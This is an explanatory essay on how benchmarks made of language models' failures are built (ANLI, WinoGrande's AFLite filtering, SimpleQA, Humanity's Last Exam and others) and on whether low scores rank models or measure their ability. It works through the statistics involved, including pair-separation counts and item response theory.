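# Benchmarks built from language models' failures: whether they separate models, and what a low score means

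## How benchmarks of model failures are made

A benchmark for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task, with its scoring rule, is called an item. A model's pass rate, which most papers call accuracy, is the share of items it answers correctly. Developers quote pass rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and track progress.

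Most older benchmarks aim to cover a subject. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for instance, draws its questions from a broad range of academic disciplines, chosen without regard to whether models would fail them. Such a benchmark is a general test. A failure set keeps only items that one or more models missed. The models used to select the items are the adversary models, and all the candidate items together form the pool.

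One reason to build failure sets is that general tests leave leading models little room to improve. These models now answer more than 90 percent of MMLU correctly, for example. Another reason is a suspicion that models earn high scores by shortcuts. In a standard task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on a well-known collection of such pairs called SNLI, but showed it only the second sentence of each pair. It still picked the right one of the three answers 72 percent of the time, which means the wording of the second sentence often indicated the answer.

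### Questions gathered by hand

The simplest method is to write down questions that models already get wrong. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) collects 30 of them as the Linguistic Benchmark. Each question had to be easy for the average adult, belong to one of six types (puzzles, spatial, relational, counting, linguistic and popular science), and be answered incorrectly by at least one designated model. Williams and Huckle did not formally define "easy" and judged it as best they could.

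Many of the items are famous puzzles with the difficulty taken out. In the Monty Hall problem a game-show host opens a losing door and then offers the contestant a switch, and switching pays. In the version by Williams and Huckle the host opens nothing and merely asks whether the contestant would like door 2 instead, so there is no reason to move. Claude 3 Opus announced that this was the Monty Hall problem and advised switching. Another item gives a girl named Sally three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, and asks how many sisters Sally has. GPT-4 Turbo answered two. (She has one.)

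Williams and Huckle marked the answers by hand on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, with 60 percent for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, so their results are average marks and not strictly pass rates. Their entry condition is also weaker than it sounds, because the average mark could still have been above 85 percent if only one of the seven models tested had failed each item. The average was about 28 percent, so the low marks are due more to their skill at writing misleading questions than to the entry condition.

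### Writing new items against a model

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write examples and see how a model responds to each one. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known benchmark made this way, ANLI, for the same sentence-pair task. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received a short passage and one of the three labels. They had to write a sentence for which that label was correct but which the model would label wrongly. They immediately saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and up to ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, the worker wrote down why it might have failed.

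One passage reported the assassination of a Mexican newspaper editor. The worker wrote that another person had "laid waste to" him. The statement follows from the passage, but the model labeled it undecided, probably because it had not learned the idiom.

A writer can also seem to fool a model by mislabeling a sentence, so other workers checked each apparent success. Two of them had to agree with the writer's label. If the two disagreed with each other, a third broke the tie. Nie and colleagues discarded the items on which the writer and checkers still disagreed.

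They ran three rounds. The first adversary model was BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa. For the second round they trained several copies of RoBERTa on more data, including the first round's items, and for the third they trained it again with the second round's items added. In these later rounds the writers faced a randomly chosen copy at each turn, so they couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The writers' task got harder in the second round, when the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Each round ended with a test set of 1,000 or 1,200 items, all of them checked errors by that round's adversary.

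OpenAI used a looser rule to build SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The annotator then read answers from four OpenAI models and had to write a new question unless at least one was wrong. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the question was kept only if the two agreed.

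A SimpleQA question could therefore be included even if three of the four models answered it correctly, whereas an ANLI item had to fool the one model in use at the time. For most of the collection, the four were GPT-4 models from different dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that makes mistakes on easier questions. OpenAI did this to let easier questions in, so that the benchmark would give some signal on small models too.

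A language model can also write the questions. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that can search the web and run Python code. The system starts from questions in an existing benchmark, then either moves to a new topic or varies a detail of a question it has already tried. It searches more in areas where the target model has been failing. With GPT-5.2 as the writer and MMLU as the starting point, the small model Llama 3.1 8B missed 86 percent of the new questions and DeepSeek V3.2 missed 36 percent. These figures come from different sets of questions, though, because the search follows each model's own errors.

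### Filtering an existing pool

Adversarial filtering takes a finished pool of items and removes those that an adversary model can easily answer, without writing new ones. The standard procedure is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced in *WinoGrande* to build a test of common sense.

A WinoGrande item is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it. Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school: which? Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions, and other workers approved about 53,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of those to tune RoBERTa to the task and then set them aside. They ran the other 47,000 through the tuned model and kept its internal representation of each item, a long list of numbers known as an embedding. From there the procedure works only with the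 embeddings:

1. Draw 10,000 items at random and train a very simple classifier on them, one that can only weigh up the numbers in an embedding and add them together, to guess the right option.
2. Let the classifier guess the answers to all the items it did not train on.
3. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
4. Give every item a predictability score: the number of correct guesses divided by the number of guesses made by classifiers that had not trained on it.
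5. Among the items that score 0.75 or more, delete the 500 with the highest scores.
6. Start again with what is left. Stop when a round turns up fewer than 500 items to delete, or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

Filtering left WinoGrande with 12,282 items, roughly a quarter of the original set. One of the removed items was a sentence about a monkey that loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A classifier can solve it without understanding the sentence, by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved.

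Le Bras and colleagues later formalized the method. For any subset S of a dataset D, let R(S) be the average accuracy that simple classifiers reach when they train on one part of S and guess the rest. The ideal filter would find the S with the smallest R(S) among subsets of at least n items. Checking every subset is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with the size of D. But R(S) is a sum with one term per item, and that term is the item's predictability score up to a constant, so repeatedly deleting the highest scorers is a greedy approximation to the ideal filter. The repetition matters, since RoBERTa still scored 72.1 percent on SNLI when they filtered it in a single pass with a single model, but 62.6 percent when the full procedure cut it to the same size. It scored 92.6 percent on the original.

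The items AFLite keeps differ somewhat from the items RoBERTa gets wrong. AFLite removes items whose answers a crude classifier can predict from RoBERTa's embeddings, without testing whether the full model can answer them. The filter is also lenient, since an item stays if the classifier scores below 0.75 on it, and blind guessing between two options already scores 0.5. Nor does the filter distinguish items that contain a shortcut from items that are genuinely easy. People's accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may be removing some genuinely easy examples along with the flawed ones.

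Both of these papers applied the filter to training and test items together. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to filter only the test items, using classifiers that had never trained on those items. The first round usually removed more than half of them.

### Screening experts' submissions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) combines several of these ideas at a much higher level of difficulty. For *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors invited academics to submit closed questions from their own fields, each with a worked solution. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question was accepted. Nearly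 1,000 people contributed.

Before a question could reach a human reviewer, it had to get past the models. Those were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and for questions without an image also o1-mini and o1-preview. An item that asks for an exact answer had to stump all of them. A multiple-choice item had to stump all but one, to allow for a lucky guess. (The main text of the paper words the multiple-choice rule differently and asks that the models do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions can disagree: one hit among four models is 25 percent, more than the 20 percent that guessing among five options would bring.)

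The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who helped the contributors sharpen them. That left 6,000 candidates, from which the organizers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 for the public set and held others back for a private one. The models used to screen the questions still scored above zero on the finished benchmark, because a model can miss a question one day and answer it correctly the next. But the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe the low scores at release as partly a product of the design.

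The 70,000 figure counts attempts rather than distinct questions, so dividing 13,000 by 70,000 to get 19 percent does not give the share of the experts' questions that models failed. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer choices, and try again. A question that passed the screening in its fifth version may account for five attempts. Even a count of distinct questions would not give the pass rate of any one model, since an exact-answer question was rejected if any of the six models answered it correctly.

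### Two questions about one score

People use scores on failure sets to find out which of several models is better (the relative question) or how good a model is (the absolute question).

A model's score on such a benchmark can differ greatly from its ability, as the first round of ANLI shows. BERT agreed with the writer's label on about 70 percent of the sentences, although every writer was trying to fool it. The test set contains only checked sentences from the other 30 percent, so BERT scored zero on it. It would also have scored zero if the writers had fooled it 1 percent of the time, or 90 percent. On the ordinary SNLI test, the same model scored 91.3 percent. Readers can estimate a model's ability from its score only if they know how much of the pool the makers discarded, and the counts published for HLE don't allow this.

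A failure set can rank models correctly even when its scores don't reflect their overall performance. If one model passes 95 percent of a pool and another passes 90 percent, and they pass 10 and 5 percent of the failure set, the order is right but the failure-set scores are useless as a description of either model. A hard set doesn't guarantee the right order, though. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger adversaries lowered nearly all scores, as intended, but the order of the models changed with the choice of adversary. Conversely, an accurate estimate that a model can answer nine-tenths of the questions in a field doesn't show whether another model can answer more.

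## The view that hard items restore differences that easy tests have lost

The case for failure sets starts with the need to compare models. Once every strong model answers more than 90 percent of a general test correctly, few items remain on which one model can be right and another wrong, and only those items can show which model is better.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 items, and both answer the same 900 correctly. Of the other 100, model A alone gets 40 right, model B alone gets 20 right, and both miss 40. A scores 94 percent and B scores 92. If the test's makers drop the 900 items that both models answer correctly, A scores 40 percent and B scores 20. A still leads by 20 items, and the test costs about a tenth as much to run. In general, if every model passes E of the N items, dropping those E items multiplies each gap between two pass rates by N/(N − E) and can't change the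 models' ranking.

The wider gap isn't stronger evidence by itself, because A wins 40 items and loses 20 in both versions. Two equally good models would split 60 items that unevenly 1–2% of the time. The makers get stronger evidence if they spend the savings on more items like the last 100. With 1,000 of those, A would win about 400 and lose about 200, a split that two equally good models would almost never produce by chance.

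This arithmetic covers only items that every model in the comparison passes. The makers of a failure set drop the items that the adversary models pass, including some that another model might have missed. Dropping those items loses information about rank and can put the adversary models at a disadvantage.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 reasoning tasks that were once difficult for leading models. By 2025, leading models scored above 90 percent on it, and Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) argued in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that it no longer separated the newest models well. Eight of the tasks also had only two possible answers, so a model could score well by guessing, and some tasks had shortcuts. In a task about naming the shape drawn by a list of commands, three line commands always meant a triangle.

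Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one that called for similar skills. All but one of the new tasks have 200 items. The researchers tested each draft on two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). They revised or replaced a task until both models scored below 70 percent. The result is a failure set only in a loose sense, because they applied this rule to whole tasks and the two models could still pass many of the individual items.

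Making a task harder sometimes required finding out how a model was solving it. In one of the old tasks, models had to evaluate expressions such as "(not True) or False". Kazemi and colleagues first made the expressions much longer, but accuracy stayed high because the model was treating each expression as a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

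The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8 percent on the finished benchmark. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8 percent. These are harmonic means, which are much lower than ordinary averages when a model does well on some tasks and badly on others. For n tasks with accuracies a₁ to aₙ, the harmonic mean is

n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ).

Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to reward models that reason well across all tasks. A model that scores 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. They added one point to every accuracy to avoid dividing by zero. The plain share of correct answers was 23.9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 54.2 percent for o3-mini.

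The choice of average also affects how the models rank. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered 34.9 percent of the items correctly, more than any general-purpose model, but its harmonic mean was only 6.8 percent, behind both Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. R1 scored zero on two tasks, tracking objects and finding meeting times, and without them its harmonic mean would be about 15 percent. A very low task score also does not always mean bad reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues found that most models scoring below chance had run on too long and begun to produce nonsense before giving an answer.

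The new benchmark did separate the models, though, with accuracy ranging from 10.6 percent for the small model Llama 3.1 8B to 54.2 percent for o3-mini. It also showed where the models differed. On counting objects in a long list, o3-mini scored 90 percent and the general-purpose GPT-4o scored 6.5 percent, but on recognizing sarcasm GPT-4o led by 38.5 percent to 24. A random tenth of the items was enough to rank the five best models in the same order as the full set.

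### Humanity's Last Exam since its release

Scores on HLE have risen quickly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, reports 2.7 percent for GPT-4o and 8.0 percent for o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both released after the exam, scored 21.6 percent and 25.3 percent. All four models answered without tools such as web search or code execution.

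Companies now often quote scores that models achieved with tools. R&D World (2026) collected scores with and without tools from the developers' own reports on four models from spring 2026, which are in the last rows of the table.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | – |
| o1 | 8.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 |
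| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Tools added almost 11 points to GPT-5.5's score and between 5 and 6 to Mythos 5's, narrowing Mythos 5's lead from 17.6 points to 12.3. Comparing Mythos 5's 64.5 percent with tools to GPT-5's 25.3 percent without them therefore exaggerates the progress between the two models.

The questions are public, so a model with web access might find the answers online. *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model then read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer on such a site, and Anthropic marked the answer wrong in confirmed cases.

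The cleanest comparison is on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which tests models without tools and uses the same instructions and automatic grader for all of them. In late November 2026 it listed 55 results, from 2.7 to 54.8 percent. Strong models' scores cannot spread that widely on a test where they all score above 90 percent.

Part of the rise could have causes other than ability. GPT-4o and o1 were among the models used to screen the questions, which lowered their scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were not. The makers of later models have also had access to the public questions. Neither advantage guarantees a high score, since Claude 4 Sonnet, which also came out after the exam, scored 7.8 percent, about the same as o1. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.7 points, with margins of error of 1.7 and 1.6 points. Both models had the same two advantages, so the selection of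 questions can't easily explain the difference between them.

The benchmark's builders warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The argument that hard items restore differences therefore doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o, at 2.7 percent, is really worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 4.1 percent.

Humanity's Last Exam is also running out of room for higher scores. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint of the same name, which presented it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The version published in *Nature* a year later dropped the word "final". In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated edition, HLE-Rolling, in which harder questions from the private set replace some easy ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of models, replaced the exam in its main index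 with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version.

Scores on other hard tests have approached the maximum even faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 scored 88 percent and GPT-5.5 about 75 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A hard test may separate the leading models for only a few months, so benchmark builders have to keep writing harder ones.

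Stricter scoring can sometimes restore differences between models even on easy items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. These are differences in reliability, and ranking models by reliability may not give the same order as ranking them by how hard a problem they can solve.

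### The further claim about human experts

*Humanity's Last Exam* also takes the low scores as evidence of "a marked gap" between language models and the best human experts on academic questions with definite answers. It argues that specialists wrote and solved the questions, so each answer is within human knowledge, and a model that misses nearly all of them lacks something that specialists have.

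They add that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. By that standard, the 2026 scores mean that much of the gap has closed.

This conclusion needs more support than the argument about saturation does. Hard items can rank two models if the better one tends to answer more of them correctly. Measuring a gap between models and experts also requires knowing how experts would score on the same questions, most of which lie outside any one person's field.

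### Models released at the same time

GPT-5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o, and almost any test with enough room for scores to rise would show a difference that large. People choosing a model usually compare ones released close together, which can be much harder to tell apart. For example, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, date Claude Fable 5.1 to September 1, 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 to September 22. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or exceeded Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. A benchmark that separates GPT-4o from GPT-5 may not separate these two.

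HLE itself has produced near-ties. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 followed with 54.9. Opus 5 scored 54.4 on a lower effort setting, which limits how much work a model does on each answer. Changing Opus 5's setting made about as much difference as switching to Fable 5. The test used 2,158 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about two points.

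Differences in settings can also distort the scores companies publish when they launch a model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its comparison showed the model leading Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 49.1 to 41.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test. But Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable was running at very high effort and Carbon at medium.

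Scale Labs uses the same settings wherever it can, yet five of the results on its November leaderboard fell between 44.3 and 46.5 percent, each with a margin of error of about two points. It ranks one model above another only if their ranges don't overlap, so all five tie for second place.

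## The view that the absolute score reflects how the items were selected

A benchmark can rank models correctly and still give a false idea of how good they are. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that absolute scores are worthless on any test that consists only of a model's failures. He was writing for other researchers in natural language processing, many of whom he thought had overreacted to industry hype and were now "underclaiming", or describing language models as less capable than they were.

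Bowman feared that researchers would lose credibility by underclaiming. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to people who say the system doesn't understand language. The company may then ignore the same people when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased.

### Bowman's argument

If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. This is true of both poor and excellent models, so the zero doesn't show how good the model is. Other models that closely resemble it should also score very low, regardless of their ability.

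The same could happen to a person. When people label sentences, many of their disagreements are matters of judgment, and even a perfectly careful and well-qualified reader will sometimes differ from the majority. That reader would score zero on a test made up of only those cases, but it would be absurd to conclude that the reader can't read. The example needs differences of judgment rather than ordinary slips, because a reader who holds a minority view of a sentence will give the same answer again, whereas one who misread it will probably read it correctly the next time.

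Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He considers whether the tests can compare models a largely separate question and leaves it to others, including Phang and colleagues.

BERT's zero on the first round of ANLI fits the argument. Nie and colleagues also published a more informative number, the share of all written sentences that fooled the model and were confirmed by checkers as correctly labeled. It was 18 percent in the first round and 8 and 9 percent in the next two, when the adversary models were stronger. The researchers suggest judging models by this error rate, as long as the writers are equally good and the passages equally hard.

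### Claims that rest on these scores

Bowman found papers that cited ANLI without mentioning how its makers had chosen the sentences. Talmor and colleagues (2020) used ANLI to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences", and Hidey and colleagues (2020) used it to claim that models find numerical reasoning difficult.

The claim about numbers doesn't follow from the data. Nie and colleagues sorted 500 items from each round by the kind of reasoning they required, and 38 percent of the first round's items involved numbers or quantities. But BERT had mislabeled every first-round item in the sample. To tell whether it was worse with numbers than with other things, one would also need to know how often numbers came up in the sentences it labeled correctly. If that share was also 38 percent, BERT handled numbers as well as it handled everything else.

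Bowman objects to a similar use of adversarial filtering. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) cited results on data filtered with AFLite to argue that systems built on language models involve no real language understanding. AFLite relies on weak classifiers, so it doesn't force the full model's score to zero. But Bowman points out that it can still distort the score by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill under test.

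He proposes that anyone who reports that a model has failed a test should state what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He includes the comparison with current models because people often keep citing a weakness after newer models have overcome it. In 2017 Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the best system they studied scored 39 on one version. A newer model scored 69 in 2019, but papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

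### What happens when the model tries again

Today's chatbots can score above zero on items they have already failed. BERT always gives the same label to the same pair of sentences, so it fails those items every time. But as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains, reasoning models usually run at a non-zero temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word partly random. The same model can therefore get an item wrong on one attempt and right on the next.

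Let p be the chance that a model answers a given item correctly. The item enters the failure set if the model misses it, which has a chance of 1 − p. The model then has a chance p of getting it right on a second try. If E stands for the average over the whole pool, the model's expected score on the failure set is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p].

The formula assumes that the model hasn't changed and that its attempts are independent of each other.

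Suppose a model is tested on a pool of 1,000 items. It nearly always answers 800 of them correctly, has an even chance on 150, and never solves the other 50. The table shows how many items of each kind it should miss, and how many of those it should get right on its next try.

| Items in the pool | Chance of a right answer | Missed once | Right on the next try | Missed five times running | Right on the next try |
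|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.95 | 40 | 38 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 75 | 37.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| **1,000** | | **165** | **75.5** | **54.7** | **2.3** |

The model scores 83.5 percent on the whole pool, about 46 percent on the items it missed once, and about 4 percent on the items it missed five times in a row, though its ability is the same in all three cases. The items it missed once include 40 that it nearly always gets right, and it misses hardly any items of that kind five times in a row. A result selected for being unusually bad tends to be followed by a better one, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

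A little algebra shows what the score on a model's own failures does measure. If m is the model's score on the pool, the formula is equal to

m − Var(p) / (1 − m),

where Var(p), the variance of p, is a measure of how much the chance of success differs from item to item. A model with an 83.5 percent chance on every single item has no variance, so it scores 83.5 percent on its failures as well. A model that always gets the same 835 items right and the same 165 wrong scores zero. The two are equally good on the pool, but one fails at random and the other fails consistently.

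Randomness therefore makes the score of zero that Bowman describes less certain, but his conclusion still holds. Two models with the same pass rate on the pool can score anywhere from 0 to 83.5 percent on the items each one failed.

### Why models scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam

The same arithmetic explains why the screening models scored above zero on HLE, a result that *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes to this kind of noise.

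Their scores were still far below 46 percent, partly because an exact-answer question without an image was included only if six models all answered it wrong. If all six had the chances of success in the table, an item that each missed once would be like an item that one model missed six times, and each model would score only about 2 percent on the resulting set.

Guessing also contributes to the score. About 24 percent of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. A model that guessed at random on those and missed everything else would score at most 4.8 percent on average on the whole exam. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below that, at 2.7, 4.1 and 4.6 percent. A model can do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions if it picks the same wrong option each time it sees a question, because it then misses that question in both the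 screening and the exam.

The exam's makers could have filtered more strictly, for example by testing each question many times, but they chose to keep questions that models sometimes get right. This helps explain their warning about small changes in scores near zero. A rise from 2.7 to 4.6 percent might mean that a new model knows more, or that it spreads its guesses more evenly over the options.

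### Models that had no part in the selection

Bowman's argument applies most directly to the adversary model at the time of selection, when its score is zero whatever its ability. A later model is in a different position because nobody chose the items for its mistakes. If it has a chance q of answering a given item, its expected score on the items that the adversary missed once is

E[q(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = E[q] − Cov(p, q) / (1 − E[p]).

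E[q] is the later model's score on the whole pool. The covariance, Cov(p, q), is positive if the two models tend to do badly on the same items. In that case, the later model also scores lower on the failure set than on the pool, even though its answers weren't used to select the items. If the covariance is zero, the later model should score the same on both.

Suppose the later model's chances of answering correctly are 97, 80 and 40 percent on the three groups of items in the table. It then scores 91.6 percent on the pool, 72 percent on the items that the adversary missed once, and 43 percent on those the adversary missed five times. Its score still depends heavily on how the makers chose the items.

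But the later model's score also depends on what it can do. If it couldn't solve any of the 50 items that always defeated the adversary, its score on the pool would drop by only 2 points, to 89.6 percent. On the items that the adversary missed five times, its score would drop from 43 to 7 percent. The lower score would be evidence of a real limit, though only on problems of that kind.

When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same data as BERT, it scored 47.6 percent on the first round of ANLI, where BERT had scored zero. BERT's score was therefore a poor predictor of even its close successor's. RoBERTa still scored far below the 92.6 percent it reached on SNLI, but selection can't explain the whole gap, because ANLI's passages are longer and its writers were trying to mislead the model.

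The later rounds of ANLI support Bowman's point about similar models. A sentence that fooled one of several copies of RoBERTa might not have fooled the others, yet RoBERTa scored only 19.3 percent on the second round and 20.4 percent on the third, well below the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

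How similar two models must be to share their failures is less clear. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, describe 607 new mathematics problems, each with a whole number as its answer. The problems' authors tried them on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking and rejected or revised those that didn't cause failures. Five other models then attempted each problem five times:

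| Model | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 |

GPT-5 did best, although it is an earlier model from the same family as GPT-5.2 Thinking, so belonging to that family evidently does not guarantee a very low score. But GPT-5 may be the strongest of the five, and if one wrong answer was enough to admit a problem, many of the problems may have been ones the screening models could often solve.

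GPT-5's pass rate on competition-style mathematics in general can't be inferred from its score of 58.4 percent without knowing how many drafts were rejected. The score also depends on which kinds of problems were kept. Cabrera and colleagues found that models failed somewhat more often on problems with long statements or long solutions, so most models would score lower on a set with more of these problems.

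On HLE, a model's absence from the screening made little visible difference to its score at first. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in the screening, scored 8.5 percent on the questions without images, while o1, one of the screening models, scored 8.0 percent on the full exam. The questions may have been hard for every model of that generation, or R1 may have shared particular weaknesses with the screening models, and the scores alone don't show which. But the screening models probably didn't fail just by bad luck, because R1 would then have scored much higher than they did.

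A high score on a failure set is easier to interpret than a low one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes Apex, a set of 12 competition problems on MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. Its makers searched the competitions of 2025 for problems that looked hard enough, and kept only those that Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 each failed four times out of four. A problem that every model had an even chance of solving on each attempt would pass this filter about once in 65,000 times. The four models were therefore bound to score close to zero on Apex, however well they did on other competition problems.

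By May 2026 the best model scored 80 percent on Apex. That model can solve most of the problems that had repeatedly defeated four leading models, and Bowman's argument gives no reason to doubt it. If the problems that were hard for the older models also tend to be hard for it, it should do at least as well on the wider range of problems from which Apex came. A low score, however, doesn't limit how well a model could do on the wider range. The hypothetical model that scored 7 percent on the problems the adversary failed most persistently would still answer almost 90 percent of the pool correctly.

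## The view that discrimination depends on the match between items and models

Apex could hardly separate the four models that had screened its problems, but it clearly separated a later model from them. The problems hadn't changed, so how well they separate models must depend on which models take the test. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, starts from this idea. A test separates people or models well when their abilities are close to the difficulty of its items.

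If this view is right, using harder items helps to separate strong models only up to a point, because items that are too easy or too hard for the models don't separate them.

### Counting the pairs that an item separates

An item separates two models if one answers it correctly and the other doesn't. If k of m models solve an item, each of those k models differs from each of the other m − k, so the item separates k(m − k) pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs. An item that none of them solves separates 0 pairs, one that a single model solves separates 11, and one that six models solve separates 36, the maximum.

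Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, made this count from twelve models' answers to IndiaFinBench, a general test of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation.

| Models that solved the item | Items | Pairs separated by each item | Share of all separations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 | 13 |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20–27 | 18 |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27–36 | 69 |

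The 134 items in the last row make up 33.0 percent of the benchmark and account for 68.9 percent of its separating power. The 148 items in the first row contribute none of it, because all twelve models solved 143 of them and none solved the other 5. Pall concludes that covering a subject and separating models are different goals, and that expert-written questions every competent model can answer add coverage but don't help separate models.

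Most of the IndiaFinBench items that fail to separate models are too easy, whereas those in a strict failure set are too hard. Six models screened the text questions for HLE, which gives 15 pairs of models to compare. An exact-answer question had to stump all six, so it separated none of those pairs at screening. It can separate them on the finished exam only if some of the models' answers change on another attempt. A multiple-choice question that one model solved separated five pairs.

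The count doesn't show whether the stronger or weaker models solved an item. If only one of twelve models solves an item, the item separates 11 pairs, whether that model is the strongest or the weakest. Knowing whether an item separates models in the right order requires an estimate of which models are stronger. The splits also depend on the scoring rule. Pall first scored the answers by matching them against the reference text and then had another language model judge most of them. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of the twelve models was slightly negative, at −0.27, though with so few models that figure is compatible with no relationship.

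### Item response theory

Item response theory, which testing organizations use for exams such as the GRE, supplies that estimate by placing test takers and items on a single scale. Each model has an ability, θ. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In the two-parameter version of the theory, the chance that the model answers the item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. If the item's discrimination, a, is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73 percent chance and a model one unit below it has a 27 percent chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88 and 12 percent, so the item separates the two models more sharply.

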